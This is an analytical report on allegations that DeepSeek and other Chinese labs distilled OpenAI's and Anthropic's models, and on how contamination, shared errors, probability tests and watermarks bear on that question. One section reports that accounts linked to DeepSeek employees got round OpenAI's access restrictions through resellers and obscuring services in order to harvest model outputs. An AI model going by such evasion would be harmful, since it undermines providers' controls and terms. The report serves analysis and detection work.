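In the same passage, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had probably also used leading open-source models to create synthetic data, which makes the contribution of OpenAI's own models harder to isolate. If DeepSeek was already using other teacher models, losing OpenAI's might have delayed it by a few weeks while it generated more data elsewhere, or by much longer if only OpenAI's models could supply good examples of long reasoning. The letter contains no evidence about which is more likely.

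OpenAI came closest to a claim about capability when it told the committee that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was the first company to deploy a replica of its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1. OpenAI's implied argument is that DeepSeek must have had help that American labs lacked. But American labs could also have bought access to o1, and DeepSeek may have been first simply because it worked out sooner how to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning.

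The committee's finding became firmer as others repeated it. The body of the report, under the heading "Potential Unauthorized Distillation", says that distillation was highly likely and violated the companies' terms of service. The executive summary calls the techniques "unlawful". The majority's press release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawful material. The committee's Democrats appear to have kept a "likely" in their own version, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

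A year later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told the same committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. "External data" can mean any text that DeepSeek did not write, including ordinary web pages, so the description is not an admission of distillation. Mahmood also pointed out that DeepSeek's V3 had called itself ChatGPT, but that could have the same alternative explanation as Grok's refusal.

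OpenAI and the committee are not two independent sources. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* noted that OpenAI had influenced the committee's report, and CyberScoop traced the report's quoted evidence to an unnamed OpenAI executive. The committee also spoke to other companies, whose "high confidence" adds some support. How much depends on whether those companies had seen suspicious traffic on their own services or were relying on OpenAI's account, which the report leaves unclear.

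### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a long supplement. DeepSeek wrote there that it had pretrained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not included such text on purpose. In its exchange with the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

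The paper says DeepSeek began R1's later training with a few thousand readable reasoning examples, drawn from human annotators and from the outputs of R1-Zero, its model trained by reinforcement learning alone. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its own partly trained model. By this account, R1's teacher models were DeepSeek's own.

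R1-Zero is the most relevant evidence on the question of capability. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, so most of R1's mathematical ability could have arisen without any reasoning traces from OpenAI. OpenAI's outputs could still have helped by improving the base model or supplying better examples for the later stages of training.

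Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told *Nature*'s news team that he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had since tried the published recipe, and he inferred from their results that it probably worked well enough without those examples. This is a reasonable argument, and it makes it more likely that DeepSeek could have built something like R1 by itself. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek would have done so by January 2025 or only by the summer.

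Outsiders have to take the important part of DeepSeek's account on trust, as they do with OpenAI's. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, and referees can question a description of a dataset without being able to inspect it. DeepSeek's denial about copied reasoning examples also doesn't address everything in OpenAI's letter. Employees could have used OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data even if every example in the final training set came from a DeepSeek model.

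### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American labs. The memo said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The routes included unauthorised resellers and third-party services that hid where requests came from, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer, the investment firm that its founder also started, answered Reuters.

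This evidence of access goes beyond the statements of January 2025. OpenAI now attributed the accounts to DeepSeek's employees and described how they got in, whereas Microsoft had reportedly only suspected a link. Code that collects outputs also suggests that the employees wanted the answers as data, since an engineer who only wants help with a program has little reason to write such code.

But much of the memo concerns what DeepSeek did after it released R1 in January 2025. Requests that an employee sent in late 2025 cannot have improved R1, though they might have improved the company's next model. FDD, a Washington think tank, treated the memo as new evidence for the older allegation and suggested that DeepSeek might have used more advanced Western models to speed up its training, but did not estimate how much time this might have saved. FDD also mentioned claims by some developers that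 DeepSeek's mid-2025 update of R1 had drawn on Google's Gemini. If they are right, it is even harder to attribute any gain to OpenAI's models.

The accounts also defined distillation differently. Reuters explained it as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers, so a reader might think that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT to grade its own model. FDD described it as training one model on another's outputs, which might suggest that DeepSeek had trained its model on ChatGPT's answers. These two methods would probably have very different effects on a student model.

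According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also expressed concern in the memo that companies which charge for their models are at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals, and that this could erode America's lead. It warned that copied models often lose the original's safeguards in areas such as biology and chemistry. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called the conduct part of the Chinese Communist Party's "steal, copy, and kill" playbook.

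Other American companies soon made similar accusations, and Anthropic published counts of the traffic that it attributed to DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs. An article on the website Just Security concluded from these disclosures that it was "now clear" that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. That may be true, but records of access cannot establish it. They show that Chinese labs wanted the American models' answers, but they do not show how those answers affected the labs' own models.

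### From access to months

The labs' efforts to get the answers are some evidence that the answers were useful. DeepSeek's employees would hardly have gone to the trouble of evading OpenAI's restrictions if they thought its outputs were worthless. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, similarly argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the extent of the Chinese efforts suggests distillation brings at least some benefit. But this supports only a small minimum benefit, because a few dozen accounts are cheap for a company with thousands of AI chips and would have been worth buying even if they saved only a few days of work.

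A better estimate would need records that outsiders do not have:

| Case | What the evidence bears on | Who holds the records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bard and ShareGPT, 2023 | Training use | Google |
| ByteDance's Project Seed, 2023 | Access and training use, both partly admitted | ByteDance, OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Grok's refusal, 2023 | Training use, or text from the web | xAI |
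| Microsoft's observation, reported January 2025 | Access | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| OpenAI's letter to the House committee, 2025 | Access, and some indirect evidence of training use | OpenAI for the requests, DeepSeek for the training |
| DeepSeek's R1 paper, September 2025 | Training use, which DeepSeek denies | DeepSeek |
| OpenAI's memo, February 2026 | Access | OpenAI |

OpenAI and Microsoft could publish every request they hold and still not show what R1 gained from the answers, because that depends on how DeepSeek used them and how R1 would have turned out without them. DeepSeek could provide much better evidence by training R1 again without the disputed data, or by publishing the results of any such run it made at the time.

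Some of the same documents give figures in months, but these are estimates of the lead, not of how much distillation reduced it. *DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with an unnamed American AI executive who puts America's lead at about three months, not the 18 that some in the industry claimed. The 15-month difference doesn't measure the effect of distillation, because both figures are estimates of the actual lead and not of what it would have been without distillation.

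Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, gave a different figure in testimony to another House committee in 2025. He considered DeepSeek's V3 roughly equal on benchmarks to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months before V3. The two models' public releases, in June and December 2024, were about six months apart. Fist's comparison is more careful than the executive's remark, but it also describes an observed gap and doesn't show how far behind DeepSeek would have been without distillation.

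DeepSeek also had other advantages that could explain its progress. *DeepSeek Unmasked* itself cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the company had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, and reports that it had substantial funding from High-Flyer. Toner also mentions illicit methods that don't involve distillation. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology, though Toner does not link the intruder to any Chinese lab. She considers Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs can follow so quickly, though she finds the size of its role unclear from the public evidence.

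In January 2026, after obtaining records from Nvidia, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's support had allowed DeepSeek to "dramatically improve R1". In another document, the committee credited R1's abilities to OpenAI's outputs. Both could have contributed, but the committee has not estimated how good R1 would have been with only one of them.

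## AI-generated text on the web as another explanation

A model can pick up a rival's name or turns of phrase from ordinary web pages, even if its developer never sent the rival a request. This web contamination weakens any inference from what a model calls itself to how its developer trained it. When Grok cited OpenAI's policy and DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT, many people took it as a sign of copying. People still use this argument. An article Hindustan Times carried in October 2026, in discussing how much Chinese labs distil, mentions that their models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

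### How a rival's name gets into a model

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT who made it and posts the reply, "I'm ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI", on a forum. Common Crawl, a non-profit that scans the public web about once a month, saves the page. A follower lab downloads it along with billions of others and pretrains a model on them. If most of the chatbot conversations in the crawl are with ChatGPT, "ChatGPT" is the most likely word after a chatbot's "I'm", and the model learns this like any other pattern.

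The model can't learn its own name in the same way, because its pretraining text dates from before its release. The developer has to supply the name in fine-tuning. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes cases where models give the wrong name mainly to developers doing this step badly. If the fine-tuning examples are too few, or in only one language, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

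Some of the cases that Li and colleagues collected are hard to explain by distillation from a rival. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Google had little obvious reason to distil Wenxin, but the Chinese web presumably contains many of Wenxin's answers.

Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, is a more awkward case. It appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek replied that widely used public datasets contain such links. That explanation is possible, but a company that had distilled ChatGPT would also have reason to give it.

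A rival's style can spread the same way as its name. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compared English web pages from 2026 with pages from 2023. Em dashes became about twice as frequent, and the frequency of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled. Constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare. A model pretrained on the 2026 web will absorb more of this style than one pretrained on the 2023 web, so chatbot-like phrasing is weaker evidence of distillation than it used to be.

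### How much of the web is AI-generated

The largest measurement is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors. They ran Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, on every page. They ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, only on pages with English. To measure false alarms, they ran the detectors on pages crawled before 2022, when hardly any web text came from AI. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. On labelled test sets, it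 caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of AI texts in other languages. They corrected their estimates for both false alarms and missed AI text. The correction is least reliable outside English, because it uses AI text from 2023-era models and pools all the other languages, including Chinese.

Their growth rates imply that the share was about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. Contamination is therefore a more plausible explanation for a model pretrained in 2026 than for Bard or the first Grok, although 2% of a web crawl is still a lot of text.

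Pew Research Center also used Open Pangram, on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls, and got a much lower figure of 10% for July 2026. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, which Pew attributes largely to false alarms. Pew didn't correct the 10% for missed AI text, but this can't explain the whole difference. If the detector missed 28% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the true share would be only about 13%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from which pages each team chose and the threshold at which it counted a page as AI-written. The AI-written share of English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

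New pages contain far more AI text than old ones. Pew flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a publication date. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and list-style pieces. It reports that about half of new English articles are primarily AI-generated, a share that has been flat since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors missed less than 2% of AI articles on average, but Graphite generated those test articles itself and did not test any that a person had edited afterwards.

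These percentages are weak evidence of how often a crawl contains a chatbot's name. If a dog-walking service has ChatGPT write its home page, the page adds to the AI share and spreads ChatGPT's style, but it doesn't introduce its author as ChatGPT. Developers also filter their crawls, so the training data may contain less AI text than the raw web. For self-identification, the relevant number is how many posted conversations survive the filtering, which only the developer can count.

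### How often models give the wrong name

Giving the wrong name is fairly common. Li and colleagues found it in 7 of the 27 models they tested in 2024. *Just Ask* (2026) found it in 11 of 41, including models from Mistral in France and AllenAI in the United States. Some of the 11 claimed more than one developer: five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic.

The two papers explain the wrong names differently. *Just Ask* infers that text from these prominent labs dominates the data on which developers fine-tune. Li and colleagues attribute the wrong names to hallucination, because the confused models' answers differed statistically from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence against rebranding, where a company sells ChatGPT under another name, but weaker evidence against distillation. A lab that fine-tuned its own model on a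 modest number of ChatGPT's answers would also have a model that answers differently from ChatGPT.

The way researchers ask also affects how often a model misidentifies itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a program that repeatedly rewrites its questions until a model contradicts its own identity. DeepSeek's V3 falsely claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts. Its score fell to 7% under a stricter rule that excluded questions containing identity-related words. Names in the questions probably prompted many of the false claims, and claims prompted this way are poor evidence of what was in V3's training data.

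### What a wrong name is worth as evidence

A wrong name is evidence of distillation only to the extent that it is likelier with distillation than without it. In terms of odds,

odds of distillation after seeing the name = odds before × P(name | distilled) / P(name | did not distil).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Its denominator has to account for contamination, because a lab that never distilled still trains on AI-generated text from the web.

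Suppose that 30% of labs that distil ChatGPT get a model that sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, and that 25% of labs that don't distil it do too. The likelihood ratio is 30/25 = 1.2. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a lab had distilled ChatGPT should move to about 55% after seeing its model call itself ChatGPT, and someone who started at 10% should move to about 12%.

These numbers are invented, and the published counts can't replace them. Knowing that 11 of 41 models give a wrong name doesn't help much without knowing which of the 41 developers distilled. Models with public training data could provide some of the missing information. If one of AllenAI's Olmo models claims to come from OpenAI, for example, anyone can search its training data for the reason.

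The ratio could even fall below 1, because a lab that distils on purpose knows that the teacher's name is in the answers and can delete it with a simple search, while a lab that only crawls the web may never think to look for it. ByteDance's employees allegedly discussed masking data similarly. A model that always gives its correct name may therefore still have been distilled from another model.

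Now suppose the evidence is a quirk of one particular Claude model, such as an odd way of retrying a failed search, and Anthropic released that model a month after the follower finished collecting web data. Perhaps 20% of labs that distilled that Claude model would have a model with the quirk, compared with 1% of other labs, whose models could have it by coincidence or from a later batch of web text. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so the person who started at 50% should now be about 95% confident, and the one who started at 10% should be about 69% confident.

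Even then, the follower may not have queried Claude directly. It could have trained on a published collection of Claude's answers, or learned from Claude secondhand, as Inkling may have done. Some models whose answers identify them as DeepSeek may have started from DeepSeek's public weights.

### Telling contamination from querying

Dates are the easiest thing to check. If the teacher came out after the follower collected its web data, the teacher's text can't have been in the crawl. The exact collection date is in the follower's records, but an outsider can often work out the latest it could have been. If GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, as Z.ai says, that base model dates from June 2026 at the latest, so its web data predates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. If a distinctive behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in GLM-5.3, it would have to come from post-training, where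 fresh web text is a possible but much smaller source.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that DeepSeek used in its own defence. It started with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1, so the model's pretraining data can't have contained o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. On this point, the experiment is cleaner evidence than R1-Zero, whose base model came out after o1. But the model has only 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than R1, and the experiment doesn't rule out help from older ChatGPT answers that were already on the web in August 2024.

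A second approach is to look for traits that people seldom post. OpenAI hid o1's actual chain of thought from users (Nolan, 2025), so hardly any of it can have reached a web crawl through forums. If a follower's visible reasoning matched the peculiarities of those hidden traces, contamination would be an unlikely explanation. This test can be done without the follower's data, but it requires the original traces, which only OpenAI has. To convince anyone else, OpenAI would have to publish some of them, which would give other labs material to train on.

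Outsiders could learn more from tool use. A coding agent searches files, runs programs and reacts to error messages over dozens of steps, but users tend to post the finished code and not the log of those steps. A researcher with ordinary access to both models could give them the same tasks, note any odd habits they share, and search Common Crawl for those habits in public text. Some developers do publish agent logs, so the search is worth doing before claiming that a habit is absent from the web.

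Comparing a base model with its finished version helps show when a trait appeared. Lee and colleagues found that base models falsely claimed to be other models far more often than finished ones did. The rate fell from 21% to zero after post-training for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 29% to 8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They interpret this as more distillation in the base models. Contamination seems at least as good an explanation, because base models are trained mostly on web text and developers teach them their proper names only later. It would also explain why Meta's base model made false claims more often than Alibaba's.

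A trait is more suspicious if the finished model has it and the base model does not. Lee and colleagues observed a related difference between Alibaba's models. The closed Qwen-Max-0919 often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. If the models shared a web crawl, the difference would have to come from other data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also been public for only about three months, if "0919" stands for 19 September 2024. But outsiders can properly compare base and finished models only when a lab releases both, and Alibaba has not published the base model behind Qwen-Max.

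The most direct test is to remove the AI text from the crawl, pretrain the model again and see whether the trait disappears. This requires the follower's training data and a lot of compute, and current detectors would filter the crawl poorly. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues report for Open Pangram, an English crawl that was 33% AI text would still be about 12% AI text after filtering. Using only pages from before 2022 would leave less AI text, but the model would then know nothing about the past few years, and any loss of ability could come from that gap rather than from removing the AI text.

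A cheaper experiment needs nothing from the follower. Researchers could pretrain small models on public crawls from different years, give them the same brief fine-tuning without any rival's outputs, and count how many call themselves ChatGPT. This would estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, at least for small models.

### What contamination does to the counterfactual

Web text can pass on ability as well as names. If thousands of people post ChatGPT's worked solutions to programming problems, a model that pretrains on them learns some programming from ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pretraining data contained a significant volume of reasoning traces, and that these helped the base model produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could then improve. They don't say how many of the traces came from AI.

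Training on this text probably helps a model much less than querying does. A lab that queries Claude can ask for ten thousand solutions in the area where its model is weak, while a crawl contains whatever people happened to post. About four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured was on the least connected parts of the web, such as the sites of small businesses and local clubs, where few pages would help a model write better code. Some of this text may also make a model worse.

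Closing accounts would not remove the benefit a follower gets from AI text on the web, however large that benefit is. Suppose a follower is five months behind the frontier, would be six months behind if it had never queried a rival, and would be six and a half behind if its crawl had also been free of AI text. Blocking its accounts could widen the gap by one month at most. The other half-month comes from text already in public archives, and customers of the American labs add to that text whenever they post a model's answer.

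The half-month counts toward the months erased only if the counterfactual also removes AI text from the web, as Microsoft tried to do for its own model. Any estimate of what better account security would achieve should exclude it.

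## Shared errors and other likenesses between models

A rival model's mistakes are harder to delete from training data than its name, because the developer first has to notice them. If a follower's model gets the same things wrong as Claude, and in the same way, that could be better evidence of distillation than if it calls itself Claude.

Shared right answers are much weaker evidence that one model learned from another than shared mistakes are. If two pupils both write that the capital of Australia is Canberra, nobody suspects copying. If both write Wagga Wagga, one may have copied from the other, but if both write Sydney, it is hard to tell, because many people make that mistake on their own. An investigator therefore needs to know how often models make the same mistake without having learned from each other.

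### How often unrelated models make the same mistake

If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly, and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they have a one in three chance of picking the same one. Of 300 questions that both get wrong, they should give the same wrong answer to about 100.

Real models choose the same wrong answer far more often than random choice would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, so 180 matches on 300 such questions would be ordinary. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

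When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are more accurate overall. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the four-option data, two models of average accuracy match on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two points. This weakens shared errors as evidence of distillation, because the models suspected of distilling Claude are among the more accurate ones and could match it often for that reason alone.

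One reason for the high baseline is that some wrong options are tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Sometimes the question may be at fault. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question where the answer key lists B but all four tested models answered D. Models can also favour particular letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options and found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, followed the letter rather than the question, though this pattern depended on a single small model.

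A fair test of shared errors has to allow for models' habits of picking certain letters and for wrong options that tempt many models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model to estimate how often their letter habits alone would make them match. The estimate was 31%, but the models matched on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also allows for tempting options, by checking how often other models that fail the same question agree on a wrong answer. For example, if two models both name Sydney as the capital of Australia, that is weak evidence of a link between them because it is a common mistake, while both naming Wagga Wagga would be much stronger evidence.

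Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put likeness on a single scale:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If both are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, then κ = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A κ of zero means they are no more alike than their accuracy implies. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rises with accuracy.

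The newest models are alike too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better, and reports an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and open-weight models was only 0.07. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an excess agreement of 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.272 for GPT-5.4 with itself when asked twice and 0.040 between two human readers. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can be this similar, a Chinese model could be just as similar to Claude without having been distilled from it.

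All these baselines depend on the assumption that the models compared are unrelated. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers so that distillation would not distort the result, but this excludes only distillation within a company. If several of their 130 models had been trained on ChatGPT's output, the shared mistakes would have raised the baseline, and a test against it would miss real cases of distillation.

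An investigator can learn somewhat more by comparing the suspect model with several possible teachers. Suppose a follower's model and Claude give the same wrong answer to 72% of 1,000 questions that both get wrong. Random error is about 1.4 points, so this rate is clearly above 60%, but it is unremarkable for two accurate models. If the follower's model matches GPT and Gemini on only 62% of such questions, and those models are as accurate as Claude, distillation could explain the ten-point difference, but so could overlapping training data.

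Extreme similarity between two models probably has a cause other than distillation. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Shared weights seem a more likely explanation than distillation, because a student trained only on its teacher's text would be unlikely to match it so closely.

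### Similar answers

Most people use chatbots for free text rather than multiple choice, so Lee and colleagues also compared whole answers in their January 2025 paper, which includes the identity questions to which DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave a false name. A judge model scored how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5. The prompts covered general requests, mathematics and real ChatGPT conversations.

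An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Lee and colleagues read the high scores as signs of distillation. But when they counted shared word pairs instead, V3 scored 0.220, hardly more than Llama's 0.213, so the ranking depends on the measure. Their study also doesn't show how similar an undistilled model of V3's quality would be. Of the likenesses between models, style is the weakest evidence of distillation, because models can pick it up from AI-generated text on the web and developers can change it with modest fine-tuning.

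The identity questions did not clearly separate R1 from V3 either. Under the strictest rule, R1 falsely claimed to be another model in 5% of attempts and V3 in 7%. Lee and colleagues attribute the closeness to R1 being built on V3, so the test does not show whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers in the later training that turned V3 into R1.

### Tests that use token probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to each token of a text, and models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to work out which questions a student model saw in training. The method has the student answer a question and examines roughly the first 300 tokens of the answer. For each token with probability p below a high threshold τ, it records the shortfall τ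 − p, and the score is an average of these shortfalls, each raised to a fixed power. The student assigns higher probabilities to its tokens when answering questions from its training set, so its score on those questions is lower.

Researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about four-fifths of a public set of reasoning examples and kept the rest for comparison. A test for whether the model had seen a question in training had an AUC of 0.918, meaning that it ranked a seen question as more likely to be training data than an unseen one 91.8% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen questions, it identified 47% of the seen ones.

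This test doesn't identify the teacher, because the student might be just as certain if it had trained on a human's answers to the same questions. It could be much more informative if a provider ran it, though. Suppose Anthropic has logged 500 unusual questions from an account it attributes to Moonshot. At the published rates, the test would flag about 235 of them if Moonshot had trained on them all, and about five if it had trained on none. A high count would link access to training, which the accusations of 2023 to 2025 mostly did not do. It is unknown whether the rates would hold for a far larger model, with those questions making up only a tiny part of its training data.

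To find the teacher, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to public questions and measure how much better the suspect predicts them than the earlier model did:

score = loss of the earlier model − loss of the suspect,

where the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.90 on Llama's answers and 0.95 on Claude's. Judged by the suspect alone, Llama looks like the teacher. But if the earlier model's losses were 1.00 and 1.20, the suspect has improved by 0.10 on Llama's answers and by 0.25 on Claude's, which points to Claude. Llama's text was just easier to predict.

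Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small students on the answers of three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 out of ten candidates for seven published models known to have learned from it. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, accuracy on those seven models fell to zero. This is a serious problem for accusations that a model was distilled from Claude or GPT, because their providers hide or summarise the traces.

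Deciding whether a model had any of the candidates as its teacher was harder than picking the most likely one. The method was right in 63 of 76 cases when its threshold was set on other students of the same teachers, but in 46 when the threshold was set on other teachers. Guessing would give 38. With the threshold set on other teachers, the method also falsely named a teacher for 5 of the 19 students. An investigator testing whether Claude was a model's teacher would therefore want some known students of Claude to set the threshold.

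Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on disputed models, with results they call preliminary. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the method pointed to R1, which was released between QwQ's preview and final versions. For R1, it ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. A second check uses o1's tendency to produce unusual characters. It measures how much worse a model predicts o1's answers when plain codes replace those characters. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for students deliberately trained on o1 and 0.94 for R1.

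R1's gap is thirteen times that of a known student, which is too large to read as a sign of heavier distillation. Rawat and colleagues had to use a much smaller, earlier DeepSeek model as the reference for R1, and much of the gap may reflect other differences between the two models. For OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, the best reference they had was GPT-2, and the method ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest as possible teachers. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work.

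Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, attach an error rate to the verdict by building both kinds of model themselves. They trained 50 "shadow" copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 50 more on reference answers to the same questions. For each of 500 questions, they worked out whether the suspect predicts Qwen's reasoning more like the first group or the second, and added up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. The suspect's p-value is

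(1 + number of independent shadows that score at least as high) / (50 + 1),

so it can't be lower than about 0.02. The test flagged every distilled suspect at that level and no independent one, though a single question was almost useless (an AUC of 0.67). Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning were still flagged, at a looser level of 0.05.

This result comes from one small teacher and student, and Chen and Du assume that the auditor's questions were in the suspect's training data and that the suspect's training resembled that of the shadow models. A model trained on the reasoning of an open-weight model belongs to neither group of shadow models, and it might look more like the distilled group because it too has learned to reason at length. Ruling that out would require a third group, trained on another teacher's reasoning.

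### Watermarks

Providers can also watermark their text. A watermark uses a secret key to steer the random choice among plausible next tokens, so the text reads normally but anyone with the key can detect the pattern. A student model trained on this text picks up a faint trace of it. Similar training methods and tempting wrong answers can explain shared errors, but they can't explain a pattern that depends on a secret key, so the trace is much less ambiguous evidence of distillation.

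In *Watermark Basins*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues look for that trace using only the suspect's answers. They have the teacher answer questions under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each set of answers, they calculate the direction in which training on it would push the parameters of a small separate model, and remove any directions common to ordinary models. They then do the same for the suspect's answers. If the suspect's direction is closer to the real key's than to any decoy's, the p-value is 1/1000.

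At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%. The trace remained after reinforcement learning that followed distillation, but further fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples removed it from the students' text. With the easiest setting, the test then detected 3% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. The trace appears mainly in the subject the students were distilled on. Students distilled on competition mathematics showed no sign of it when Chang and colleagues tested them on chat.

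According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text generated by Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. Kimi K3 came out in July, so testing for the watermark can't settle whether Moonshot trained it on Claude. Later Chinese models could be tested, but only with Anthropic's key. Even a positive result would not prove that a lab had queried Claude, because the lab could have trained on published collections of Claude's answers, which carry the watermark too.

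### Capability profiles

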